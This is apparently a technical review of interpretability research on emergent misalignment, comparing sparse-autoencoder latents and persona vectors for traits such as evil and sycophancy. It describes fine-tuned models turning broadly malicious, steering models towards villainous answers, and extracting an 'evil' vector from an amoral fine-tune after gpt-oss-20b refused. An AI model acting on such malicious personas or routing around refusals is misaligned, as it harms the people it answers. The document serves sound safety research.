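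The ranking can still be useful. Nearly all the candidates came from near the top of a list of more than 100,000 latents, so the missing correlation concerns only the order within that small group. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested the ranking more directly by fine-tuning Llama on bad financial advice while penalising changes in 20 chosen latents. Penalising 20 random latents from the whole dictionary didn't reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 that had shifted most reduced it partly, and penalising 20 that had also passed steering tests reduced it much more. Most latents are inactive on any given text, so doing better than random latents is only weak evidence that the ranking is useful.

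In these searches, the ranking narrows the dictionary to a few hundred candidates, and people and steering experiments have to narrow it further. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on steering and tested all 1,000 of their candidates. Vetter and colleagues needed three to five hours to test one latent at one strength in Gemma 3 27B, so testing 1,000 would have taken at least 3,000 hours on a single graphics processor. Choosing about 30 by label is much faster, but it loses part of the appeal of using a dictionary.

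A person who selects latents by label has to know what to look for. Vetter and colleagues took their themes partly from OpenAI's results, so their success with latents about jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm only weakly confirms that these themes are the important ones. They would probably have skipped a latent labelled "miscellaneous fiction", which was one of the ten strongest in GPT-4o. The random control makes it unlikely that they missed many strong latents, but 50 draws from a list of 200 could easily miss one or two.

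OpenAI's researchers have since proposed a better way to choose candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer, instead of how far its activation changed. For a latent with decoder vector *d*, the estimate at each token of the prompt is

−(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*),

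where *a* is the activation, *ā* is its average over many other prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss on that answer responds to small changes in the activation. Suppose the activation is 3 units further along *d* than usual, and each unit raises the log-probability of a misaligned answer by 0.2. The latent's attribution is then 0.6. The researchers subtract the attribution for an aligned answer to the same prompt, and average the differences over 35 such pairs.

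The estimate assumes the effect grows in proportion to the activation, which is only roughly true, but one gradient calculation covers every latent in the dictionary. The estimate also doesn't require a comparison with the model before fine-tuning. In a model trained on inaccurate health information, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The top latent by attribution was also the strongest in steering, raising misalignment by 53 percentage points. It is most active on heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

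### Dependence on the dictionary, the layer and the training method

A search can only find latents that the dictionary contains, and these depend on its training data. Arditi and Chen trained three more dictionaries at the same layer of Llama, each on a different mix of text. They found substantially fewer latents related to misalignment in the dictionary trained only on pretraining text than in those trained on data that included conversations. Leaving out the examples of bad advice and insecure code made little difference, so the original result didn't depend on training the dictionary on misaligned behaviour. Arditi and Chen describe this comparison as preliminary.

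Earlier work on refusals supports the same conclusion. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes an attempt to rebuild the "refusal direction", a vector that controls whether a chat model declines a request, from a dictionary's latents. When the dictionary was trained on general text, its best refusal latent was worse for steering than the refusal direction. A dictionary trained on conversations rebuilt the direction more accurately and with fewer latents. Training on a base model's activations over conversations also worked better than training on a chat model's activations over general text, so the choice of text seems to matter more than the model.

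OpenAI nevertheless found the toxic persona latent with a dictionary trained only on pretraining text. This may be because the dictionary was much larger. With 2.1 million latents, it has room to represent rare kinds of speaker separately, while a smaller dictionary would have to merge them with others. Nobody has tested this by varying only the dictionary's size.

Most of the top latents stay the same when the fine-tuning is repeated. When Arditi and Chen fine-tuned Llama three times with different random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same in all three runs, including all ten they had picked. In Qwen, 158 were the same, but these included only five of the ten they had picked.

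Retraining the dictionary is likely to change much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of about this size shared only 30% of their latents when they differed only in their random starting weights. Those dictionaries were trained on a different part of a Llama model, but the finding probably applies here too. A new dictionary might well contain a villain latent, but it might not be the same one or steer equally well.

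The choice of layer also matters, but the evidence on which layers are best is mixed. Arditi and Chen found the strongest effects around layers 7 to 11 of Llama's 32 and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen's 28. Vetter and colleagues found much weaker effects outside the middle layers they focused on. In early layers, the latents that rose mostly concerned the structure of the prompt, and in late layers, the structure of the output. But with a different dictionary, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found latents at layer 20 of the same Llama model that could both cause and repair misalignment. Other dictionaries may therefore contain useful latents at layers where the first two teams found none.

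Finally, the result may depend on the fine-tuning method. Vetter and colleagues, like Ustaomeroglu and Qu, trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. Neither team tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights and might lead the search to different latents.

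## How a persona vector is made from contrasting system prompts

In July 2025, Chen and colleagues published a method for making persona vectors that, unlike the searches described so far, doesn't need a previously trained dictionary. They made vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

### The recipe

The researcher supplies only a trait's name and description. A capable language model then writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions, and scoring instructions for a judge (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, *PERSONA*, 2026). Half of the questions are for making the vector, and the other half are for testing it.

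In each pair, one system prompt tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to show the opposite. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), which applies the method to a small Llama model, the opposing prompt for an empathy vector tells the model to respond with detachment and treat the person's emotional state as irrelevant. The questions don't ask for the trait, but the model can show it in its answers. One question for "evil", quoted by Zeng, Emami and Choi in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash.

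The model under study answers every question under every system prompt. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers for each combination of prompt and question. With five prompts per side and twenty questions, that gives 1,000 answers per side. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with far fewer answers, 200 in total.

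A judge model then removes answers that don't follow their prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 both for coherence and for the intended trait or its opposite. Without this filter, refusals and answers that barely show the trait would end up in the "evil" average and weaken the contrast.

For each remaining answer, the researcher records the residual stream at every token of the answer and averages over those tokens, which gives one vector per answer at each layer. The persona vector at layer *l* is

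*v*ₗ = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*ₗ(*x*⁺) − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*ₗ(*x*⁻),

where *h*ₗ(*x*) is the averaged activation for answer *x*, the first sum runs over the *n*₊ answers that show the trait, and the second runs over the *n*₋ answers that show its opposite. A long answer counts no more than a short one, because the averaging within each answer comes first.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, which should include most of the subject matter because both groups answer the same questions. But if a model refuses to give evil answers to questions about violence, the judge's filter removes those responses. The questions then remain only in the "opposite" group, and some of their subject matter ends up in the vector.

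The formula gives a different vector at each layer. Lambert explains that researchers keep the one with the strongest steering effect. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer, according to Izawa and colleagues, and chose layer 20 of 28 for evil and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The choice of layer can greatly affect how well steering works. Feng and colleagues made vectors for ten personality traits in the same Qwen model and steered at five different layers. The average trait score was 71 out of 100 at layer 20 but between 50 and 57 at the other four. For "careless", it was 84 at layer 20 and below 18 at the other four. Part of this gap may come from using the same multiple of the vector at every layer, since activations are larger in some layers than in others. The earlier layers may also not yet contain the direction that works best,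 since Izawa and colleagues found that persona vectors in this model change direction abruptly at layer 20 and then stay nearly constant.

Arditi and Chen found the strongest dictionary latents in the same Qwen model around layers 11 to 15, so the best persona vector and the best latent may come from different layers. A fair comparison has to extract both at the same layer.

### When the model won't play the part

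The method depends on the model acting out the trait. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there were no evil responses whose activations could be averaged.

Zeng and colleagues got around this with a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. It did act evil when prompted, though inconsistently, with an average evil score of 56 under the evil prompts and 4 under the opposite ones. When they added the resulting vector to the original model, its evil score rose to as much as 62. So the direction worked in the original model even though the method couldn't extract it there. They didn't compare the vector with random ones of the same length, so there is some doubt about how specific the effect is to this vector.

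Refusal limits this method's use in safety work, because developers most want to monitor the traits they train models not to express. Better-trained models are also more likely to refuse. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't have this problem, because training it requires only text for the model to read.

### Three mean differences and what they cost

Persona vectors, behaviour-derived directions and fine-tuning shifts are easy to confuse, because all three are mean differences, but they require different materials.

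| Direction | Subtraction | What researchers need first | What else it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | Answers under prompts for a trait, minus answers under prompts for its opposite | A named trait and a model that will act it out | Effects of role-play and of the prompts' style |
| Behaviour-derived direction | Misaligned answers minus aligned answers | Enough answers of both kinds | Any topic, tone or length that goes with bad answers |
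| Fine-tuning shift | The model after fine-tuning minus the model before, on the same prompts | A fine-tuned model and its original | Everything else that training changed |

A developer can extract the persona vector from a well-behaved model and use it to monitor later training. The other two usually require a model that is already misaligned.

The persona vector also comes from a model following an instruction to be evil, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives malicious answers without one. The method does not guarantee that both cases involve the same direction. Behaviour-derived directions and fine-tuning shifts avoid this problem because they come from the misaligned model itself.

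All three take little computation compared with training a dictionary. If the answers average 200 tokens, the 2,000 answers for a persona vector contain 400,000 tokens. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o dictionary on 136 billion tokens, 340,000 times as many. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a smaller dictionary, a crosscoder with 131,072 latents, on 100 million pairs of activations, which is still 250 times the number of tokens in the persona vector's answers. These ratios are only a rough guide, since generating a token takes more computation than reading one.

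The fine-tuning shift probably takes the least compute of the three once the fine-tuned model exists, because it needs no judge and both models can run on the same prompts. The number of samples needed for a behaviour-derived direction depends on how often the model misbehaves. At a misalignment rate of 5%, collecting 1,000 misaligned answers takes about 20,000 samples.

Testing a persona vector can take more compute than extracting it. Zeng and colleagues tested each vector at five layers and six strengths (including zero). For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, this took almost ten hours per trait on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, testing all 53 of their traits would take about 500 hours.

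A persona vector therefore saves the most work over a dictionary when researchers already suspect one particular trait. The work grows with each added trait, whereas a dictionary is trained once and can be used for many searches. Researchers still have to test the candidate latents from each search by steering.

### How style and role-play get into the vector

A system prompt that asks the model to be evil may change how it talks as well as what it recommends. Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, for malice, theatrical tone and length. The activations average (3, 4, 1) for answers under the evil prompts and (0, 0, 1) for answers under the opposite prompts. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4, 0).

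Subtraction cancels response length, which is the same under both sets of prompts, but not tone, because the evil prompts made the model talk like a stage villain. The resulting "evil" vector has a magnitude of 5 and a component of 3 along the malice axis, so its cosine with malice is 3/5 = 0.6. Its cosine with theatrical tone is 0.8, so the vector mostly represents theatrical speech.

Steering with this vector would still make answers malicious, so a researcher who looked only at the malice score might miss the problem. The mistake would matter more in monitoring, where researchers measure how far an activation extends along the vector. A harmless pirate story with activation (0, 4, 1) would score 3.2, while a dry but malicious answer at (3, 0, 1) would score only 1.8.

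Sampling more answers wouldn't remove a consistent difference in tone, because averaging removes only random variation. The judge's filter wouldn't remove it either, because the filter checks for the trait and for coherence, not for tone. Filtering could even increase the difference if the judge gives its highest evil scores to the answers that sound most like a flamboyant villain.

Holding the tone fixed does help. If the opposite prompts ask for a kind character who is just as theatrical, their answers average (0, 4, 1), and the difference is (3, 0, 0), which is only in malice. In a real model, nobody knows the axes in advance, so researchers can match only the properties they think of. In Nadaf's approach, the model reads identical answer text under both prompts, which removes all differences in wording but not every trace of style.

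Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this kind of contamination on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They made steering vectors for ten concepts, using a variant of the mean difference that subtracts the average over all concepts. They first used examples with a natural mix of topics, then sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, the cosine between the vector and the topic direction reached 0.85, and the steering score fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction from the vector fully restored the score.

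This is close to a worst case, and the persona recipe protects against it by asking the same questions under both kinds of system prompt. The recipe doesn't protect against differences in style, though, because the system prompts themselves can change style. Xenos and colleagues also developed a correction that doesn't require knowing what the contaminant is. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts. On personality traits, this raised steering scores by 5 to 9 points out of 100 over ordinary mean-difference vectors. The ordinary vectors had gained only 8 to 17 points over no steering, so they seem to contain a fair amount that interferes with steering.

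It is harder to separate evil from role-play than from topic. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to make vectors for 275 characters in three open-weight models. The vectors differed mainly in how close the character was to the model's ordinary assistant manner. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were closest to it, and bards, tricksters and ghosts were furthest away. The researchers repeated the procedure with 240 traits and found a similar axis, with calm and methodical at one end and flippant and bitter at the other.

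Steering models far enough away from the assistant end often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style without being asked to, which suggests that the theatrical tone in the toy example is realistic. An evil system prompt describes a character unlike the assistant, while its opposite describes a helpful and harmless one, much like the assistant already is. The difference between them probably includes both a general move away from the assistant and a move towards malice, which OpenAI's dictionary separates.

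Izawa and colleagues found another sign of shared content. They made vectors for six dissimilar traits, including evil, humorous and passionate, and measured how much each attention head contributed to them. In each of two models, the same three heads were among the top contributors for every trait. When the researchers disabled high-contributing heads in the Qwen model, it became much worse at showing the traits specified in its system prompt, while disabling random heads had no such effect. They call the high-contributing heads "style modulation heads". These heads might do whatever is needed to speak in character, and every persona vector would then partly reflect that. But one head can carry many different directions, so shared heads don't prove that the vectors share much content.

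Whether theatrical tone counts as contamination depends partly on what the vector is for. Wang and colleagues think that misaligned models take on a whole character, and if that character is a villain from fiction, some villainous style belongs in the direction. The style is still a problem for monitoring, because a model that gives harmful advice in a polite, professional tone would be easy to miss. Because the vector mixes style with misalignment, it may also overlap only partly with any one latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the closest latent in their crosscoder had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with an "evil" persona vector.

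### How much the vector depends on the prompts

Feng and colleagues tested how much persona vectors depend on the prompts used to make them. They changed the model that writes the prompts, then steered Llama-3-8B with the resulting vectors and scored its answers on a personality benchmark. The average score was 9.60 with prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 with prompts from three small Qwen models. Even the lowest was higher than the 8.39 from simply asking Llama to show the trait.

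So a weak prompt writer makes the vector only somewhat less effective. The test covered ordinary personality traits, though, and small models may be less able or less willing to write good prompts for a trait like evil. It also measured only how well the vectors steer, and vectors that point in quite different directions can steer about equally well.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found exactly that. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before it was trained as a chat assistant. Such a model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex as either cruel or kind and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet...". In two other formats, the model continued a conversation or a story after reading a few examples.

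All three formats gave "evil" vectors that steered the model, with average increases of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, but the cosine between any two of the vectors was below 0.5. Changing the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to a DeepSeek model mattered much less, as each trait's vector kept a cosine of at least 0.93 with the original.

The toy example suggests that the cosines may be low because the three vectors each combine the same malice with a different style. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.7 with a shared malice direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Three such vectors would have cosines much like those in this experiment.

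But the formats may also bring out different kinds of evil. To check this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the steered answers into four types of harm described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common type with every vector. The vector from character descriptions produced more harm from wounded pride than the others did, while the vector from conversations produced more harm in the name of an ideal and almost no sadism. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the conversation vector instead produced more sadism, so the link between format and type of evil doesn't seem to hold across models.

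A low cosine similarity between a persona vector and a sparse autoencoder feature is weak evidence that the two have different effects. Three vectors for the same trait, made by the same team in the same model, had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another but still steered the model in the same general way.

### How persona vectors form during pretraining

OLMo-3's developers released copies of the model from many points in its pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction on 17 of them and found working persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors may have formed even earlier, but the method needs coherent answers, which the earliest copies couldn't write.

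Traits developed at different speeds. The "evil" vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still had little effect at the end of training. The researchers suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, whereas humour requires more skill with language.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final versions, and this rose steadily over the rest of pretraining. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, so later training seems to refine the direction without replacing it. Direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced their effect more than any other stage of chat training.

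The kinds of evil in the answers used to make the vectors also changed. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, while wounded pride and idealism stayed rare throughout. The extraction questions may partly explain this, since a question about a lost wallet is more likely to draw a selfish answer than an idealistic one.

Sadism also grew in Apertus-8B, but "evil" vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version. Early vectors for rudeness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Evidently, how long an early vector remains usable depends on the trait and the model.

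These results support Wang and colleagues' expectation that the relevant representations form in pretraining. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that the main differences between characters were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. But both studies concern directions for traits or characters that the researchers asked for, and neither shows that fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice uses the same directions.

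## Whether the directions point the same way

Researchers can compare a persona vector directly with a latent's decoder vector if both come from the same layer of the same model. Even if both methods worked perfectly, the cosine between the two vectors would usually be well below 1 because of how a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations.

### A mean difference is a sum of latents

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation *h* into

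*h* = *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*,

where *a*₁ is the strength of the first latent, *d*₁ is its decoder vector, *b* is a constant that the dictionary adds every time, and *e* is the error, or whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. If we average this over the answers in each of two conditions and subtract, the constant cancels:

Δ*h* = Δ*a*₁*d*₁ + Δ*a*₂*d*₂ + … + Δ*e*.

Each Δ is the average in one condition minus the average in the other. A mean difference is therefore the sum of each latent's change in strength times its decoder vector, plus the change in error. This holds for persona vectors, behaviour-derived directions and fine-tuning shifts.

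A persona vector would match a single latent only if the opposed system prompts changed that latent and nothing else. Suppose they change three latents, for malice, theatrical tone and the usual assistant manner. Their decoder vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The latents' average strengths are 5, 4 and 1 under the evil prompts and 0, 1 and 4 under the opposite prompts, so they change by 5, 3 and −3. The persona vector therefore has length √43 ≈ 6.6, and its cosine with the malice latent's decoder vector is 5/6.6 ≈ 0.76, even though malice changed most and the autoencoder made no errors.

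The cosine falls further as the number of parts grows. If a vector is the sum of eight parts of equal length, all at right angles to each other, its cosine with each part is 1/√8 ≈ 0.354. With 100 parts, it is 0.1.

Real mean differences have many terms, most of them small. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter and colleagues found that between 7 and 27% of a dictionary's latents changed at all after fine-tuning, which was at least 9,000 latents in each case. A small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. Some terms are also negative, because OpenAI found that fine-tuning on bad advice weakens the assistant persona latent and strengthens the toxic one.

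Averaging over tokens can also hide a latent. One of the Llama latents in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* is active just before a discriminatory quote, for example on the opening quotation mark. If a latent like this had strength 20 on one token of a 200-token answer, that token would add only 0.1 to the latent's average over the answer. The latent could still strongly affect what the model writes next.

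### Persona vectors compared with crosscoder latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken used Chen and colleagues' method to make persona vectors for three traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then computed the cosine between each vector and the Llama decoder vectors of all 131,072 latents in their crosscoder. The highest cosine was 0.38 for the sycophancy vector, 0.35 for the evil vector and 0.26 for the hallucination vector.

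These are the ten latents closest to the evil vector:

| What the latent is most active on | Cosine with the evil vector |
|---|---|
| Torture, sexual violence and sadism | 0.354 |
| Manipulation, exploitation and creating division | 0.305 |
| Prompts that try to get around safety measures | 0.268 |
| Dramatic, philosophical prose with monologues | 0.267 |
| Fraud and other illegal schemes | 0.264 |
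| Boundaries between speakers in role-play | 0.257 |
| Harmful content that sounds reasonable | 0.253 |
| Violence and domination | 0.247 |
| Confrontational or manipulative dialogue | 0.232 |
| Sexual content involving coercion | 0.232 |

The list looks like a description of a villain and has no single latent for "evil". The highest cosine happens to equal the 0.354 of the eight-part example, but this doesn't mean the vector has eight parts, because the other cosines are lower and the parts surely overlap.

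Two of the ten latents, for dramatic prose and for role-play, have more to do with performance than malice. The dramatic prose latent is also among the ten closest to the hallucinating vector, with a cosine of 0.20. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest this latent may be a shared "roleplaying" feature. That fits the suspicion that persona vectors contain some of the theatrical style the system prompts bring out.

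All of these cosines are much higher than chance would produce. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The largest of 131,072 such values is typically about 0.07, which is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero.

But random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both mean differences and decoder vectors tend to follow those directions. For example, the latents closest to the hallucinating vector have cosines with it of up to 0.26, yet they concern formal writing, corporate and legal language, numbered lists, and punctuation in structured data. A model that invents facts may well do so in an official tone, but none of these topics is specific to making things up. A fairer baseline would be the highest cosine for vectors made from system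 prompts unrelated to the trait.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether several latents together could replace a persona vector. A crosscoder gives each shared latent one decoder vector in Llama and another in Qwen3-8B. They took the shared latents closest to each Llama persona vector and averaged the corresponding Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by cosine similarity. Steering Qwen with the result produced flattery for the sycophantic vector, invented Nobel Prize winners for the hallucinating one, and manipulative, predatory answers for the evil one. Jiralerspong and Bricken give example answers but no rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the effect is. Still, the mixture of latents seems to reproduce much of the persona vector's effect, although no single latent comes close to the vector.

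The only other published figures of this kind found in a search are lower and hard to interpret. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, using a crosscoder designed to pick up small changes from fine-tuning. They found that one latent, #14016, had the main effect on misalignment. They report that it also had a higher cosine with the persona directions than any other latent, at 0.171 for the "toxic persona" and 0.175 for the "refusal persona".

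It is unclear what these two labels refer to. The relevant appendix describes making only one persona vector, for "evil". Elsewhere, the paper uses "toxic" and "refusal" as names for two latents, #14016 and #401. The figures could therefore be the cosines of one latent with two persona vectors, as the wording implies, or of two latents with the evil vector. On the first reading, the latent that makes the model malicious also points slightly towards refusal, which would be odd. It would be safer to check these numbers against the code or with the researchers before relying on them.

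On either reading, a cosine of about 0.17 is higher than the 0.07 expected by chance for a dictionary of this size, but the latent's direction accounts for only about 3% of the persona vector's squared length. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the cosine is low because their latent combines several kinds of misbehaviour, whereas earlier latents were more specific. This can't be the whole explanation, because combining the same things as the persona vector would raise the cosine. For their explanation to work, the latent would also have to contain things that the persona vector lacks. It probably does, since the words that activate it most include "crypto", "bitcoin" and "invest", which presumably reflect the training data.

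Dictionary size also affects the cosine. When Kassem and colleagues increased their dictionary to about 114,000 latents, they found roughly six related latents for distinct harmful behaviours, where the smaller dictionary had one or two. If a direction splits into six equal parts at right angles to each other, each part has a cosine of 0.41 with the original. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, so a persona vector in GPT-4o might have an even lower cosine with its closest latent, unless the larger dictionary contains a better match.

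Both sets of figures come from crosscoders, which have to represent two models at once. The search found no published cosines between a persona vector and the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, though some may exist. Calculating them would take little computation, because Arditi and Chen released dictionaries for the same Llama and Qwen chat models that Chen and colleagues used for persona vectors. The nearest substitute is Arditi and Chen's comparison of their latents with the fine-tuning shift. The "evil persona" latent in Llama had a cosine of 0.081 with that shift, barely above chance.

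### Problems with encoding a persona vector

The dictionary's encoder is the part of the network that turns an activation into latent strengths. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that using it to find which latents a persona vector contains can give almost meaningless results.

Researchers made a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of contrasting answers in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The sparse autoencoder's encoder assigned this vector a strength of 95 on latent 4888 and 36 on latent 15603. When they gave the encoder a vector of zeros instead, it assigned strengths of 89 and 36 to the same two latents, so nearly all of the steering vector's apparent content came from the encoder itself.

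The cause is a set of constants in the encoder, called biases. Gemma's activations on nearly any text have a large negative component along latent 4888's direction. The encoder learned to add a bias of 86 to compensate, which usually keeps the latent near zero. Both sets of answers have the negative component, so subtracting one from the other removes it from the steering vector. The encoder still adds the bias, so the latent activates strongly. Scaling the steering vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't help because it can't restore the missing component.

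The other problem is that latents can't have negative strengths, while a mean difference usually contains negative terms. Of the latents that were active on either side of the corrigibility contrast, 51% were more active on the side without the trait. The encoder sets these to zero, so the result omits them.

Negative terms can also make unrelated latents appear. In the same experiment, latent 14004 was active on the answers without the trait, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either set of answers, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine of −0.82. A vector pointing away from 14004 therefore looks like one pointing towards 3517, and 3517 appears in the encoder's output as part of the vector. In a persona vector, a weaker assistant manner could similarly appear as an unrelated latent with a striking label.

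Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately, then subtracting the latent strengths. The encoder then gets the kind of input it was trained on, and changes in latent strength can be negative. OpenAI did much the same when it compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, as did Vetter and colleagues when they compared models fine-tuned on harmful answers with models fine-tuned on good ones. These problems therefore don't affect their rankings. However, the dictionary makes errors in encoding each set.

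The order of averaging and encoding matters as well. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) describes averaging the activations for each side of a personality trait, encoding the two averages and then subtracting. An encoder sets weak signals to zero, so encoding an average gives a different result from averaging the encodings. Suppose the encoder subtracts 1 from every signal and sets negative results to zero. If half the tokens have a signal of 0 and half have a signal of 4, the average encoded strength is 1.5, but encoding the average signal of 2 gives only 1.

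*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch differently, by training a small dictionary on steering vectors instead of activations. Its decoder has no constant term, so every rebuilt steering vector is purely a sum of learned parts. But because those parts come from steering vectors, they wouldn't show whether a persona vector contains a latent already found in the model's ordinary activations.

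Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided the encoder by comparing persona vectors directly with decoder vectors. But the cosine between a persona vector and a latent's decoder vector doesn't measure how much of that latent the persona vector contains, either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) explains that when two decoder vectors have a cosine of *c*, adding one of them at strength α also shifts the reading along the other by about α × *c*. Suppose a persona vector consisted only of a latent for violence, and a second latent's decoder vector had a cosine of 0.8 with that one's. The persona vector would then also have a cosine of 0.8 with the second decoder vector, even though it contained none of the second latent.

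This makes it hard to say how much of the evil vector the ten latents in the table explain. Several of them concern violence or manipulation, so their decoder vectors probably overlap. If all ten decoder vectors were at right angles, their squared cosines with the evil vector would add up to the share of its squared length they explain, which would be 73%. With an average cosine of 0.2 between the decoder vectors, the share would be only about 26%.

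### Directions learned from different datasets

If every dataset produced its own direction for misalignment, a persona vector could match at most one of them, and comparing the two methods would matter less. Several groups have tested whether the directions differ by comparing those derived from the behaviour of separately trained models.

Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that these directions converge across models with emergent misalignment from different datasets, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Nadaf later reported a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where separately trained misaligned models shared a direction with a cosine of 0.90, compared with a measured baseline of 0.11.

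Directions from contrasting prompts also agree across subjects, though less closely. Nadaf extracted the directions that distinguish reckless from cautious speakers in each of four subjects. The overlap between subjects averaged 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. This overlap is an average of squared cosines, so 0.513 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.72. The overlap was similar for all six pairs of subjects, including those that involved code.

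Convergence alone doesn't show that the shared direction represents malice. When Nadaf did the same for writing style, the overlap between subjects was even higher, at 0.801. A formal tone is much the same in medicine as in programming, so a direction for formality will converge across subjects even though it has nothing to do with misalignment. The shared part of the misaligned models' directions could likewise include a change of tone or a weaker assistant manner.

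*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict the convergence result. The researchers also derived directions from behaviour, following the method of Soligo and colleagues, but found that the directions from three datasets were nearly at right angles to each other. They conclude that these datasets share no single "evilness" vector.

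The difference probably comes from the kind of misalignment. Bakman and colleagues trained models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding or sharing research data openly. The models applied the same behaviour where it was wrong, for example by favouring one sex in hiring or recommending that an app share private data. A judge scored answers out of 100 for misalignment. On the gender questions, the share of coherent answers scoring 70 or more rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, that share was never above 2%.

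These models had learned specific bad habits without becoming malicious in general, and there is no reason to expect favouring one sex and sharing private data to use the same direction. The two results are compatible if broad misalignment uses a shared direction and narrow misbehaviour doesn't. A shared direction for broad misalignment would also help explain why OpenAI could find latent #10 from a single misaligned model, and why that latent affected models trained on quite different subjects.

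Some of the contrast may also come from the measurements. Researchers usually test emergent misalignment on the same general questions whatever the training data, but Bakman and colleagues used different questions for each dataset, so each direction may partly reflect its dataset's subject. They also averaged the cosines over all layers, which could hide agreement at a few layers. A cleaner test would be to train a broadly misaligned model and a narrowly misaligned one on the same subject and compare their directions layer by layer.

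### Low cosines and similar effects

When two methods recover the same direction, the cosine between their vectors can be above 0.9. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean differences with vectors from logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates two sets of activations. The average cosines were between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and honesty in Llama, and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. The evil persona vector and its closest crosscoder latent have a cosine of 0.35, so by this standard they are clearly different directions.

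Vectors that point in different directions could still have the same effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that persona vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic, controlled sycophancy about as well as a vector made for that purpose, though none had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with it. The paper cautions that a small shared component can have a large influence on behaviour, so the low cosines don't prove that the vectors work through separate mechanisms.

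High cosines don't guarantee similar effects either. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made vectors to get models to mention hints they had seen in a question. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had little effect on most of the questions. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on the others even though it wasn't aligned with their vectors. But that vector came from an earlier layer, and a low cosine between layers may only mean that the model represents the same thing differently in each.

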